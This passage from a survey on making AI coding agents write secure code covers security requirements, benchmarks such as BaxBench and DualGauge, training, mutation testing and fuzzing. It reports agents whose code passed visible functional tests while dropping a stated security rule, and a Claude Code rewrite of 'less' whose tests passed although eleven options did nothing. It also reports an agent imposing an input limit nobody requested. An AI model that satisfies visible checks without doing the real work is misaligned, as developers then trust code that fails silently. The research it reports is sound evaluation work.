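| Transport security (3) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Nine other categories (69) | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The application-specific model helped most with rules that no general standard could contain, such as protecting the last administrator or preventing anyone from reopening a cancelled booking. It left eight fewer failures than the ASVS in business logic and administrator safety combined. The two did equally well on input validation, where the same precautions suit most applications. The ASVS did better on authorization by one test, a difference that means little. No run combined the two, so the experiment can't show whether they work better together.

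The totals include both security faults and other faults. For example, a backend fails a conformance test if it correctly refuses a request but words the refusal differently from the interface description. Without conformance failures, the typical failure counts are 37, 29 and 22, so the application-specific model removed 41% of the remaining failures, compared with 28% of all failures.

Results within each condition differed by at most two tests, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gaps. The study used only one application, one model and one agent framework, so it is unknown how much the effect would vary with others. The same team prepared both the security model and the tests. If the two reflect the same ideas about what could go wrong, tests written by outsiders might show a smaller gain.

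Even with the application-specific model, the agent's backend failed 36 tests, nine of them on business logic, so writing the rules down did not ensure that the agent followed them.

### Requirements that a program can read

When a requirement exists only in a document, developers can merge code that nobody has tested against it. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (Arief, Akarma and colleagues, 2026) presents VNVSPEC, an open-source tool that keeps requirements as structured data next to the code and links them to test results. "V&V" stands for verification and validation.

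The ASVS is already available as data, but its entries are short. In a copy on the website Glama, each one consists of an identifier, a position in the list, a sentence or two of text and a level. A VNVSPEC requirement also has a reason, a priority, a method of verification and acceptance criteria, with optional links to clauses of a standard. The method can be a test, an analysis, an inspection, a demonstration or a formal proof. The easily missed case from the booking table might look like this:

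```yaml
id: REQ-BOOK-004
statement: The service shall refuse a manager's request to change another person's booking.
rationale: A player could end up with a time they did not choose.
verification_method: test
acceptance_criteria:
  - The reply is the same as for a booking that does not exist.
  - The stored booking is unchanged.
priority: blocking
```

A team using VNVSPEC can import a catalogue of ready-made requirements and add its own rules, such as the ones about managers. VNVSPEC comes with five catalogues containing 116 requirements for popular programming tools, and 82 of the requirements are linked to at least one clause of a standard. The catalogue for FastAPI, the web framework in the EPAM experiment, has 22 requirements.

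A developer links a test to a requirement by writing the requirement's identifier above the test. After each run, VNVSPEC collects the results and gives every requirement a verdict. If a requirement should have a test but has none, its verdict is inconclusive, so a missing test isn't counted as compliance.

VNVSPEC also checks the wording of requirements. To measure how well this works, Arief and colleagues took 36 sound requirements and inserted one defect at a time:

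| Inserted defect | Detected |
|---|---|
| An escape clause, "where possible and as appropriate" | 36 of 36 |
| No acceptance criteria | 36 of 36 |
| Vague terms, "fast and user-friendly" | 17 of 36 |
| A second requirement in the same statement | 0 of 36 |

The third result partly reflects the counting method, since a vague term earned no credit if the original statement had already triggered the same warning. The last result is more serious, because models tend to make this mistake. *Using LLMs to Elicit Security Requirements for Service-Oriented Cyber Ranges* (2026) asked five models to derive security requirements for a cyber range, a simulated network for training and exercises. Some of the requirements covered two concerns, such as keeping data secret and keeping it unaltered, and had to be split. When a combined requirement fails its test, the failure doesn't show which half was violated,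 and if the test covers only one half and passes, the other half appears to have passed too.

The tool checks only wording, so it would pass a precise requirement that gives managers too much power. Arief and colleagues have so far evaluated VNVSPEC mainly on its own code, which has 36 requirements and 449 tests. The full check took about half a second, fast enough to run on every change. They designed the format with coding agents in mind but have not yet tested it with them.

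### Which items resist automation?

*Maturing your application security program with ASVS driven development*, a 2024 conference talk by the founder of the software company Codific, reports that unit, integration and acceptance tests could verify 162 ASVS items, or 58%. The company also wrote tests for 90 items on a fairly large web application in ten person-days. That is little time, but developers who know their application less well may need longer.

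Scanners that probe a finished application from outside cover less. AppCheck, which sells such a scanner, quotes a statement from an older version of the ASVS that most of its items are not suited to automated penetration testing. *OWASP ASVS*, from the scanner company Detectify, lists four chapters of version 4 as untestable by such scanners: architecture, cryptography, malicious code and business logic. These chapters contain 73 of the 277 items in version 4.0.3 (26%), by Lian and colleagues' count.

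Detectify claims full coverage of access control. A scanner can detect that one player can read another's booking, but it can't identify this as a fault without something like the table of 27 cases. GCVE's *CWE 862*, a copy of the catalogue entry on missing authorization, notes that manual methods may work better than automated ones for weaknesses related to design and business rules.

What it takes to check an item depends on what the item is about. These examples come from version 4:

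| Subject of the item | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform behaviour | Every response states its content type (14.4.1) | A script that visits the whole application |
| The application's own rules | Nobody can change someone else's record (4.2.1) | Tests based on a table of cases |
| Deployment | All connections to users are encrypted (9.1.1) | A test of the live system, since the code alone doesn't settle it |
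| Architecture | The team has documented and justified its trust boundaries and data flows (1.1.4) | A reviewer compares the document with the system |
| Organisation | The team models threats at every design change or planning round (1.1.2) | Records of the sessions, and interviews |

Even the simplest kind takes some care. ZAP (2021), a project that makes a free scanner, published a script for the content-type item and notes that a script with a crawler covers more pages than a person would. But the item applies to "every response", so the crawler also has to reach error messages and pages that only administrators can open.

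In the EPAM tests, the backend failed two of the three transport-security tests under every condition. The researchers expected this because a test on a local machine can't fully check protections added when the service goes live. They also left out the ASVS items on architecture, deployment and organisation, and those that depend on documentary evidence. A good score on their 221 tests therefore wouldn't establish compliance with the standard.

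These counts all predate version 5. Yardeni reports that version 5 dropped architectural requirements to focus on properties of the application, so the share of items that tests can verify may have risen. Some items still require documents, including the one on access rules. A script can confirm that the booking service has such a document and that a test exists for each of the 27 cases, but only the owner can say whether managers should be allowed to cancel other people's bookings.

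## Does giving a coding agent the security requirements make its code safer?

In most experiments, coding agents that are given the security requirements write code that withstands more attacks. The number of solutions that both work and are secure rises less, and sometimes not at all, because stricter code can fail functional tests. The EPAM study in the previous section found a benefit for one booking service. Two studies from October 2026 cover more programs and trace individual failures to their causes.

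### Requirements from a security manual

Farinha gave models a set of security requirements just before they wrote the code. The requirements came from a manual that numbers each one and lists the risk levels at which it applies. A selection program matched words in the task description against the manual and returned the requirements that seemed relevant, but no code examples. The program had no access to the tests.

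One task was to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. The selected requirements included "general validation of external input", so the agent wrote code that rejected any n above 100,000. The agent chose that limit itself, since neither the task nor the requirement mentioned one. Without the requirements, the agent's code accepted n = 10¹⁵ and ran until the test system stopped it after 60 seconds.

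The first experiment used 59 short Python tasks from DualGauge, a benchmark in which a language model judges the test results. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 did each task once with the requirements and once without:

| Result on 59 tasks | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Passes all security tests | 26 (44.1%) | 46 (78.0%) |
| Passes all functional tests | 25 (42.4%) | 20 (33.9%) |
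| Passes both | 12 (20.3%) | 18 (30.5%) |

The large gain in the top row includes code that doesn't fully work. Of the 46 solutions that passed every security test when the agent was given the requirements, 28 failed at least one functional test. Two of them did not run properly under the tests, but the judge read the code and passed them.

The bottom row is for S, the share of tasks with code that both works and is secure. Eight tasks improved and two got worse. If the requirements had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant.

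The gains were largest for path traversal, where the code passed 30 of 34 tests instead of 16, and for log injection, where it passed all nine instead of none. Log injection also had the lowest pass rate in Veracode's tests. Some of those failures may therefore have come from a missing instruction rather than a lack of ability, although the two tests differ in many ways.

The second experiment used the 28 scenarios of BaxBench, which attacks finished backends with real exploits. In the main run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each backend in a single reply, without an agent's tools. Farinha compared three prompts: one with the manual's requirements, one with no security instructions, and one with BaxBench's list of the weaknesses that its exploits target. Developers would not normally have such a list, so BaxBench treats it as an upper limit on what a prompt can achieve.

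| Instructions | Works (F) | Works and is secure (S) | Secure share of working code (S/F) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instructions | 26 of 28 | 17 of 28 | 65% |
| Requirements from the manual | 21 of 28 | 18 of 28 | 86% |
| List of the tested weaknesses | 27 of 28 | 23 of 28 | 85% |

The share of working backends that were secure rose from 65% to 86%, mainly because fewer backends worked. The number that worked and were secure rose only from 17 to 18, while the number that worked but were insecure fell from nine to three. This still helps a team that would otherwise have released those insecure backends, but the team would also have more broken backends to repair.

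When an agent wrote the backends instead, the secure share rose from 70% to 83% with FastAPI and from 75% to 84% with Flask, another web framework. The number of backends that both worked and were secure fell from 16 to 15 with FastAPI and from 18 to 16 with Flask.

### Why the stricter code failed functional tests

With the requirements, the model failed six BaxBench tasks that it had passed without them. Two of these failures were programming errors. One backend rejected every valid mathematical expression, and another used a software library that wasn't installed. In the other four, the code was stricter than the test allowed:

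- It required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1".
- It refused to start with the 11-character secret key that the benchmark supplied.
- It rejected a login request that contained an extra field.
- It rejected a request that did not state its content type.

The backend failed the test because it enforced a minimum password length. The rule is common and reasonable, but the task description didn't state it and the test's author had assumed there was no minimum. Such refusals can also interfere with the security tests. In the login example, one security test had to log in with the same extra field before it could attack, but the backend refused the login, so the test produced no result.

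Farinha then changed the test values to follow published standards, with longer passwords, longer keys and valid card numbers, and retested the agent's backends. In FastAPI, 20 backends were working and secure when the agent had the requirements, compared with 17 when it did not. In Flask, 19 were working and secure either way. This suggests the original tests hid some of the benefit, but Farinha chose the new values after seeing their results, and the FastAPI difference could be due to chance.

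When code fails a functional test because it enforces a security rule, the test is not always wrong. On DualGauge, the code for 23 tasks began to pass all its security tests once the agent had the requirements, but for 17 of these tasks it failed a functional test. Farinha attributed seven of the 17 failures to code that enforced a security rule the test did not account for. Farinha could cite a published source that supported the code over the test in only one of the seven. In the other six, the code took a sensible precaution, but no standard sets a particular limit for it. A team can avoid this conflict by choosing the limit first, such as "at least eight characters", and giving it to both the agent and whoever writes the tests.

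The samples are small. With 28 tasks, the experiment had only about a one in seven chance of detecting an improvement of 12.5 percentage points in the share of code that both worked and was secure. Each task had only one attempt under each condition. Farinha designed the manual, the database built from it and the selection program, and alone judged the causes of the failures. Experts have not reviewed the database's content. Of the 59 DualGauge tasks, 33 had also appeared in trial runs while Farinha was still adjusting the instructions. However, other researchers created both benchmarks, and Farinha has published the generated code and the record of each judgement so others can check them.

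### A defence that models could name but did not write

In *When Talk Isn't Code*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied four kinds of network software: DNS resolvers, which look up the numerical address behind a name such as www.example.com; gateways that reassemble data sent in pieces; HTTP forwarders, which pass on web requests; and firewalls. They had 15 models, all using Claude Code, write each kind three times at each of several levels of instruction, and then attacked the programs. When the models had the full security specification, the median model's firewalls, forwarders and gateways resisted every attack, but 15% of attacks on the DNS resolvers succeeded.

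Many of those successes exploited the absence of one defence. A resolver sends a question over the network and waits for the reply. An attacker who can't see the question can send a forged reply, hoping it arrives before the real one. The resolver accepts the forgery only if it matches certain details of the question, such as a random number. If the resolver does accept it, it may direct users to the attacker's machine.

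The defence, called 0x20 encoding, gives the attacker one more detail to guess. The resolver writes the name in a random mix of capital and small letters, such as wWw.eXaMPle.cOm. DNS servers ignore capitalisation when they look up the name, but they normally copy the name into the reply exactly as they received it. The resolver then rejects any reply with a different pattern of capitals. Each letter doubles the number of possible patterns, so the 13 letters in www.example.com give 2¹³, or 8,192. Resolvers have used this defence since 2008.

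Li and colleagues asked the models which security checks a DNS resolver needs. Of the 14 models that managed to write a resolver, 13 mentioned this defence in at least one of three answers. But none of the 42 resolvers that the 14 models wrote with the full security specification contained it. All 42 converted the name in the reply to lowercase before comparing it, which discards the pattern of upper and lower case.

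The security specification had not asked for this defence. Li and colleagues added one paragraph that did, and had the models write their resolvers again. The attack then succeeded in 13 of 38 runs (34%), compared with all 42 earlier runs. A different attack, which the new paragraph did not address, still succeeded 24% of the time, so the paragraph did not make the resolvers more secure in general.

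The effect varied by model. Five models wrote resolvers that resisted the attack every time, while those from Kimi 2.6 and MiniMax 2.5 failed every time. DeepSeek Pro 4 ran out of time on all three attempts with the longer specification.

A model's answers about security are a poor guide to its code. Across five checks on two kinds of software, Li and colleagues found 26 cases in which a model's programs lacked a check. In 22 of them, most of the model's answers about security had included the missing check. Listing checks on request may be easier than including each one while writing a program.

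### Worked examples, deleted rules and test feedback

Li and colleagues also tested whether an example would help models follow a rule already in the specification. In DNS, a server can refer a resolver to another server, but only for names under its own authority. A server for example.com may refer a resolver to the server for mail.example.com, but not to one for an unrelated bank's domain. They added a worked example of an attack that breaks this rule and had four Claude models write their resolvers again. The attack succeeded in 2 of 12 runs both before and after they added the example.

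The experiment is too small to establish the researchers' conclusion that the models had reached a limit in their ability to implement the rule. Even if the example had prevented both successful attacks, a change from 2 of 12 to 0 of 12 could easily have been due to chance.

They then removed rules from the specification for gateways. Large messages travel across the network in pieces, and an attacker can send pieces that overlap, so that a security filter and the receiving computer reconstruct different messages. One rule requires the gateway to discard a message whose pieces overlap. Another requires the first piece to be long enough to contain the information a filter needs. With all the rules, 2% of attacks on the gateways succeeded, compared with 6% without the rule on overlaps and 5% without the rule on the first piece. In both cases, some of the additional successes were attacks that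 the remaining rules covered.

A possible explanation is that each rule also makes the model more careful in general, but the experiment doesn't test this. The differences are small and do not remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so Li and colleagues do not treat them as a confirmed effect.

Code was sometimes less secure when the model received feedback from functional tests. Without tests, 25% of attacks succeeded against MiniMax 2.5's HTTP forwarders. When the model could run functional tests and repair its code, all its forwarders passed those tests, but 42% of attacks succeeded. That is an increase from three to about five successful attacks out of 12, which could be due to chance.

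The change was much larger for Kimi 2.6's gateways. Without tests, at most 9% of attacks on them succeeded. With functional tests and repairs, the gateways passed every visible test, but 22 of 25 attacks succeeded. The instructions listed the rule on overlapping pieces in both cases, but the code written with test feedback did not check for overlaps. The visible tests checked only that a gateway put ordinary messages back together correctly, so ignoring the rule did not affect the test results. When also given the full security specification, the same model wrote gateways that resisted 25 of 27 attacks.

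### Was the requirement missing, the code faulty or the test wrong?

A failed test can have any of three causes, and each needs a different remedy:

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stated the requirement | The DNS specification did not ask for random capitals | Add the requirement |
| The model did not implement a stated requirement correctly | A backend's validation rejected every valid expression | Repair the code, or use a more capable model |
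| The test rejects acceptable code | The test registers a user with the password "pass1" | Correct the test, and state the limit in the requirement |

Missing requirements seem to be the most common cause of vulnerabilities in practice. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined 200 publicly available web applications written almost entirely by AI agents and confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities. They attributed 55.5% of these to security rules that the user's request had left unstated, such as checking permissions on the server. They usually couldn't see the users' conversations with the agent, so they had to infer from the code and its history what the users had left out.

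A selected set of requirements can also have gaps. In one of Farinha's BaxBench scenarios, the selection program returned 41 requirements, but none covered text patterns that take an extremely long time to process. The exploit for that weakness succeeded against the backend. It failed when the model had the list of tested weaknesses, which shows that the model was able to write the defence.

A model that is able to apply a stated requirement may still leave it out of its code. The DNS specification given to the models required a limit on how long a resolver stores an answer, because an attacker could otherwise keep a false address in use for weeks. Seven of the 14 models wrote at least one resolver without this limit. When Li and colleagues had the models act as a resolver in a conversation, 14 of 15 applied it. The visible tests for the programs checked that stored answers expired on time,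 but never included an excessive storage time.

Insecure code already in a project can also make an agent less likely to meet a security requirement. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same C and C++ tasks in two versions of a project, one where similar existing code was secure and one where it had a flaw. The share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the flawed version. The effect was much smaller for new backends that only shared a folder with insecure applications. Their share of correct and secure solutions was 3.4% lower than when the folder held no other applications.

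General security instructions and warnings about existing code reduced how often agents copied its flaws but did not stop the copying. When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own flawed solutions, the agents found the flaw in 69.9% of cases, so a separate review step might catch mistakes that an initial instruction does not prevent. A team that adds a requirement should also look for older code that violates it, because an agent may use that code as a model.

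### Why naming a weakness helps so little

Zhao and colleagues found that, in SusVibes, naming the weakness type added only about three percentage points to what a general reminder had achieved. BaxBench's published results for Claude Opus 4.5, which Farinha reports, show a similarly small gain. The share of working and secure code was 56.1% with no security instructions, 66.1% with a general reminder to follow good security practice, and 68.6% with the list of tested weaknesses, only 2.5 points more than with the reminder.

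Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureVibe*, tested hints at four levels of detail, each of which added to the one before. Applied to the folder rule from the first section, they might look like this:

| Level of detail | Hint for the download function |
|---|---|
| Weakness type | Avoid path traversal (CWE-22) |
| Boundary and property | Never return anything from outside /srv/reports |
| Way to check | Request paths that contain ".." or symbolic links and confirm that the function refuses them |
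| Attack and expected result | A request for /srv/reports/../../etc/passwd must produce a refusal |

Naming only the weakness type barely improved security, while the most detailed hints helped more. Wang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty is working out the specific threat that a weakness type poses to the code at hand. However, the model that wrote the hints had seen the security tests, so the most detailed hints nearly gave away the answers. The second level of hints is closer to what an owner could write in advance.

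The researchers also looked at how GPT-5.6 Sol worked on SusVibes. Among 166 working solutions, those the agent had tested for the relevant flaw were more often secure. Solutions with security testing of any kind, including tests for other flaws, were slightly less secure. These are only correlations, and harder tasks may lead an agent to run more tests. But they fit the idea that a requirement helps by directing the agent's attention to the relevant flaw.

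General reminders can make newer models' code much safer. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of one sentence that asked for secure code, using 450 tasks in seven programming languages, built from 150 real vulnerabilities. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol's code that was both working and secure rose from 24.7% to 46.2%, while the share that worked, secure or not, fell by 1.5 points. Two of the other three models improved by about 16 points, and DeepSeek V4 Pro improved by one.

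The reminder did little to prevent weaknesses whose prevention requires a decision about the application, such as which data a reply may reveal or which other machines a server may contact. A model can add a bounds check, which keeps a program from reading past the end of an array, without knowing who will use the program. However, it can't deduce from a reminder that, for example, a club's managers may cancel other people's bookings but not change them.

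Adding detail doesn't help if it is the wrong kind. Deng and colleagues took 70 of the vulnerabilities they had found, restored each project to its state before the flaw, and asked an agent for the same feature again under different conditions. They ran each condition 210 times:

| Condition | Runs in which the flaw came back |
|---|---|
| Short request | 25.7% |
| Short request that asks for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
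| Short request, with a set of security instructions installed in the agent | 11.9% |
| Detailed technical request | 45.7% |

All versions of the request were for the same feature, and none named the flaw. According to Deng and colleagues, the detailed request led the agent to follow the technical instructions more literally and left less room for its own judgement about security. A long functional specification may therefore lead to less secure code unless it also covers security.

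Requirements that don't fit the application also have a drawback. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had Claude Code and Codex build 100 web applications twice each, once with a fixed paragraph of security requirements and once without. With the paragraph, automatic scanners reported about a third fewer problems, but the applications listed roughly twice as many outside software packages.

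The paragraph asked for password hashing, secure login sessions and access control in every application. The agents often added login features, and packages to support them, to applications that had no users. Scanner reports of serious problems in the agents' own code fell by nearly half, but reports of known vulnerabilities in the packages rose. Selecting only the requirements that apply, as in the previous section, would avoid some of the unneeded features and packages. Andročec did not check whether attackers could exploit the reported problems, so real vulnerabilities may not have fallen by the same amount.

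### Training a model to think about security

A developer who doesn't know which requirements apply can't state them. Training is another approach: it aims to make the model look for the risks without being told. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 35B, a fairly small model whose weights anyone can download, on four kinds of example:

- ordinary coding tasks with working and secure solutions
- coding tasks that name the weakness to avoid
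- planning tasks, in which the model has to work out which weaknesses a feature might have
- testing tasks, in which the model writes a test that fails on flawed code and passes on repaired code

They compared this mixture with training on secure coding solutions alone. The figures show the share of working and secure code on tasks that the models had not seen in this training, averaged over three runs:

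| Training | New features in existing projects (100 tasks) | New backends (420 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 13.3% | 18.5% |
| Secure coding solutions only | 9.3% | 27.9% |
| Coding, planning and testing | 12.7% | 32.2% |

Training on secure solutions alone helped with new backends but not with existing projects. Adding examples of planning and testing improved both results, though the score for existing projects was still no better than without training.

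Wang and colleagues then trained the model further in two ways. The first was reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted tasks and tests determined its reward, which was 0.5 for code that worked and 1 for code that was also secure. The second added guidance from a copy of the model that was given the detailed hints. At each step, training moved the model's choices closer to the copy's, so that it would later make similar choices without the hints.

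This guidance helped most on tasks where the model rarely succeeded. During reinforcement learning, about 30% of attempts to build new backends earned the full reward, compared with 15% of attempts to add features to existing projects. With so few successes, the model could learn little from rewards alone.

The best evidence comes from benchmarks not used for training. On BaxBench, the version trained with rewards improved its share of working and secure code by 6.9 percentage points. On the 78 SusVibes tasks involving weakness types absent from the training data, the version trained with hints raised its share of working and secure code from 7.7% to 19.2%. Its share of working code, secure or not, also rose from 20.5% to 38.5%. The proportion of its working code that was secure therefore rose from 38% to 50%, a proportionally smaller gain. Much of the improvement came from better programming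 in general. The trained models also did better on a benchmark of ordinary software repairs, where the best score rose from 60.9% to 65.0%.

In Farinha's BaxBench experiment, the requirements removed insecure solutions but also reduced the number of working ones. SecureVibe's training increased the number of working solutions and made a larger share of them secure. The studies used different models and tasks, so their effect sizes aren't comparable. The two methods can complement each other. Training can teach a model to look for path traversal whenever a program opens a file, but somebody still has to state which folder is permitted. Most developers also can't retrain the commercial models they use, whereas anyone instructing an agent can add a requirement.

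## How is a security acceptance test written and checked?

The table of cases for the court-booking service lists ten refusals, each of which can become a security test. In one, the service refuses to let a player cancel another player's booking.

### A refusal test and its pair

In the Python code below, `service` is a helper that starts a fresh copy of the booking service, sends it real requests and can read its database. Anna and Ben are ordinary players, and `UNUSED_ID` is a number that doesn't belong to any booking.

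```python
def test_player_cannot_cancel_anothers_booking(service):
    anna = service.login("anna")
    ben = service.login("ben")
    booking = anna.book(court=3, time="18:00")

    reply = ben.cancel(booking.id)
    unknown = ben.cancel(UNUSED_ID)

    assert reply.status == unknown.status == 404
    assert reply.body == unknown.body
    assert service.stored(booking.id) == booking

def test_owner_can_cancel_own_booking(service):
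    anna = service.login("anna")
    booking = anna.book(court=3, time="18:00")

    reply = anna.cancel(booking.id)

    assert reply.status == 200
    assert service.stored(booking.id).state == "cancelled"
```

In the first test, Ben must receive a 404 ("not found") response with the same text as for a booking that doesn't exist. The last line checks that Anna's booking is still in the database, unchanged.

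The second test is necessary because a service that refuses every cancellation would pass the first one.

A refusal test can also pass for the wrong reason. Suppose a typo in the test makes Ben's login fail. The service then turns him away as a visitor, before it checks who owns the booking, and gives the same "not found" reply. The test passes without testing the ownership check. This is hard to notice by reading the test, but easy to find by removing the ownership check from the service and seeing that the test still passes.

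### Testing the test

Suppose that this function handles cancellations, after a separate check that the user is logged in:

```python
def cancel(user, booking_id):
    booking = find(booking_id)
    if booking is None or not may_cancel(user, booking):
        return not_found()
    booking.state = "cancelled"
    save(booking)
    return ok()
```

A developer deletes `or not may_cancel(user, booking)` and changes nothing else. Ben can now cancel Anna's booking, so his test must fail. If it still passes, the test is faulty. Other deliberate mistakes show what each part of the two tests contributes:

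| Version of the code | Ben's test | Anna's test |
|---|---|---|
| Secure version | Passes | Passes |
| No permission check | **Fails** | Passes |
| Cancels the booking, then checks permission | **Fails** | Passes |
| Refuses every cancellation | Passes | **Fails** |
| Lets managers cancel bookings at any court | Passes | Passes |

In the third version, Ben gets the correct refusal, and only checking the stored booking reveals the fault. Neither test detects the last mistake. Detecting it takes another test from the table of cases, in which a manager tries to cancel a booking at a court someone else runs.

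This method is called mutation testing, and each altered version is a mutant. *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026) counts a mutant as killed if the test results differ from those on the original program; otherwise, the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed, here 3 of 4, or 75%.

Conventional tools create mutants by making small mechanical changes to code, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. A mutant for a security test should instead lack one protection but otherwise work normally. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) applied this rule to 22 tasks from two benchmarks. A secure version had to pass all the tests, and a vulnerable version had to keep working but fail at least one security test. They ran both versions three times in fresh environments and required the same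 results each time, since a test that depends on timing can pass by luck. Language models and then three doctoral students reviewed the tests, partly to judge whether the attacks were realistic.

Liang and colleagues also split their tests into visible and held-out sets by type of attack, because a random split could put near copies of the same test in both sets. When models saw the visible tests before writing the code, the share of solutions that passed all the held-out tests rose by an average of 19.3 percentage points, though it fell in two of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Most of the models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, so the effect on leading coding agents may differ.

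Mutation scores, which measure the share of deliberately inserted faults that tests catch, can reveal weaknesses in tests that experts have prepared. *HardSecBench* (2026), a security benchmark for hardware designs and low-level C code, kept a task only if its tests caught at least half of these faults. The average score was 70.2%, so the tests missed about 30%.

Language models can also write mutants. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses a model to insert privacy faults that existing tests do not detect, and then to write tests that do. The system produced 9,095 mutants and 571 tests from 10,795 classes (units of code) in Android apps. Engineers who tried it on Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73% of its tests but judged only 36% relevant to privacy.

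Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test can kill them. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) describes a way to find useful mutants. A model reads the existing tests and writes a mutant meant to pass them. If the mutant passes, a much larger set of tests checks whether it is faulty.

Tests written by agents especially need this kind of check. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, had Claude Code write a new version of less, a Linux program for reading text files. The new version passed 1,217 of 1,221 tests and went through four audits, but eleven of its options did nothing. Some of the agent's tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option changed anything. A mutant that removes an option's effect would survive such a test.

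### Five forms of security test

A refusal test covers one case that somebody thought of. Other forms cover more inputs or a different kind of flaw:

| Form | Example for the booking service | What it can find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal test | Ben tries to cancel Anna's booking | A broken rule in a listed case | Cases that nobody listed |
| Executed exploit | A search for a player's name contains a database command | A flaw that an attacker can use | Variants of the attack that it doesn't try |
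| Property-based test | Random users try to cancel random bookings | Unusual combinations that break a stated rule | Rules that nobody stated |
| Fuzzing | The service receives millions of malformed requests | Crashes and endless loops | Wrong results that look normal |
| Comparison with a reference | The old and new versions receive the same requests | Differences in behaviour | Flaws that both versions share |

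A property-based test states a rule once, and a program generates the inputs. The rule against forbidden cancellations could look like this:

```python
@given(any_user(), any_booking())
def test_no_forbidden_cancellation(user, booking):
    before = service.stored(booking.id)
    user.cancel(booking.id)
    if not allowed(user, "cancel", before):
        assert service.stored(booking.id) == before
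```

Here `allowed` looks up the answer in the owner's table of cases. It must not reuse the service's `may_cancel` function, because a mistake in that function would then affect the test and the service in the same way. The generated cases will include some that people forget, such as a manager trying to cancel a booking that an administrator made.

The difficult part is finding good properties to test. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026), a survey, reports that models in earlier work often wrote properties that were false, or trivial ones such as that a function returns a value of the right type. More recent results are better. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), an agent took most of its properties from the documentation of ten established programs, including compilers and databases. Its tests found 65 new bugs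 that the programs' maintainers confirmed.

Most of the bugs the agent reported were wrong results, which a tester who looks only for crashes would miss. But on the compilers, a fuzzer called MetaMut found 23 crashes and the agent's tests found four different ones, so the two methods complement each other. The study did not test AI-written programs.

In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (2025), Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues had Claude 4 Sonnet write property-based tests and tests with fixed examples for 16 short programming problems whose standard solutions had failed on an extended set of tests. They recommend combining the two kinds of test.

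### Fuzzing programs that an agent wrote

The oracle for fuzzing is usually just that the program must not crash or hang. Shafique and colleagues used fuzzing to compare AI-written code with human code. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 wrote new versions of ten Linux tools, including less, grep and make, from their documentation. The researchers then fuzzed these programs and the latest human-written releases.

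One study tested programs first with 4,280 random inputs, about 12 gigabytes in all, and then with AFL++, a fuzzer that alters sample inputs and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. The random inputs exposed 11 failures and AFL++ exposed 17, including four that the random inputs had also exposed. Three of the failures that AFL++ missed were in the program `less`, which it could not run.

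Of the 24 distinct failures, 19 were in the human-written programs and five in the AI-written ones:

| AI-written program | Failure | Cause | Same fault in the human version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| dc, a calculator | Hang | It tries to compute an enormous power in full | Yes |
| grep, a text search | Hang | A shared library for text patterns | Yes |
| ptx, an index maker | Crash | The same library | Yes |
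| ptx | Hang | A slow algorithm that the agent wrote | No |
| tnftp, a file-transfer program | Crash | A shared library for editing commands | Yes |

The agent's own code therefore caused no crashes, although C makes memory errors easy. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a closely managed process. Separate agents reviewed each program repeatedly, and `make` went through 14 rounds of security audits. The researchers barred the agents from fuzzing during these audits so they couldn't prepare for the final tests. A quick request to an agent may produce less reliable code.

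The slow algorithm in ptx took more than ten minutes on a 2.6-megabyte file without line breaks. Such flaws can let an attacker tie up a server with a small input. *SAFuzz* (2026) presents a fuzzer for finding them. Because fuzzing needs a lot of computing, the tool is designed to focus on the AI-written programs where it is most useful.

The table also shows a weakness of comparing a program with a reference. Four of the five failures occurred in both versions for the same reason, so a test that looked only for differences would have missed them. Some differences are also not security flaws. For example, the new tnftp ignores accented letters at its prompt, while the original accepts them. The manual does not cover this, so somebody has to decide which behaviour is right.

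If one user cancelled another user's booking, a fuzzer that looks only for crashes and hangs would not detect it, because the service would reply normally. To detect such faults, the fuzzer needs a rule about who may do what. *Enhancing REST API Fuzzing with Access Policy Violation Checks and Injection Attacks* (2026) adds nine oracles, or automated checks, for access faults and common injection attacks to EvoMaster, an open-source fuzzer for web services. With them, the fuzzer found hundreds of new faults in 52 services. EvoMaster also writes a runnable test for each fault, which a team can add to its acceptance tests.

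### Test suites that models help to write

In *DUALGAUGE*, Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025) used models and human reviewers to build the benchmark that supplied Farinha's 59 short tasks. The full benchmark has 307 tasks and 3,785 tests, with an average of 6.2 functional and 6.1 security tests per task. Each task is a plain-language description with no code, so the same tests work for solutions in Python, C++ and JavaScript.

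Three models proposed the tests. People then removed wrong or repetitive ones and added missing cases. The functional tests cover each stated requirement with ordinary values and values at the limits. Each security test specifies an attack and an effect that the attack must not have. For example, a program may reject a dangerous path or convert it into a safe one, and either counts as secure if the program reads no forbidden file.

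One task is to write a function that loads a data file from a certain folder. Its functional tests include an empty file, a list and a file that doesn't exist. Its security tests include a path that leads outside the folder, a file designed to run code, and a file with references that expand until they fill memory.

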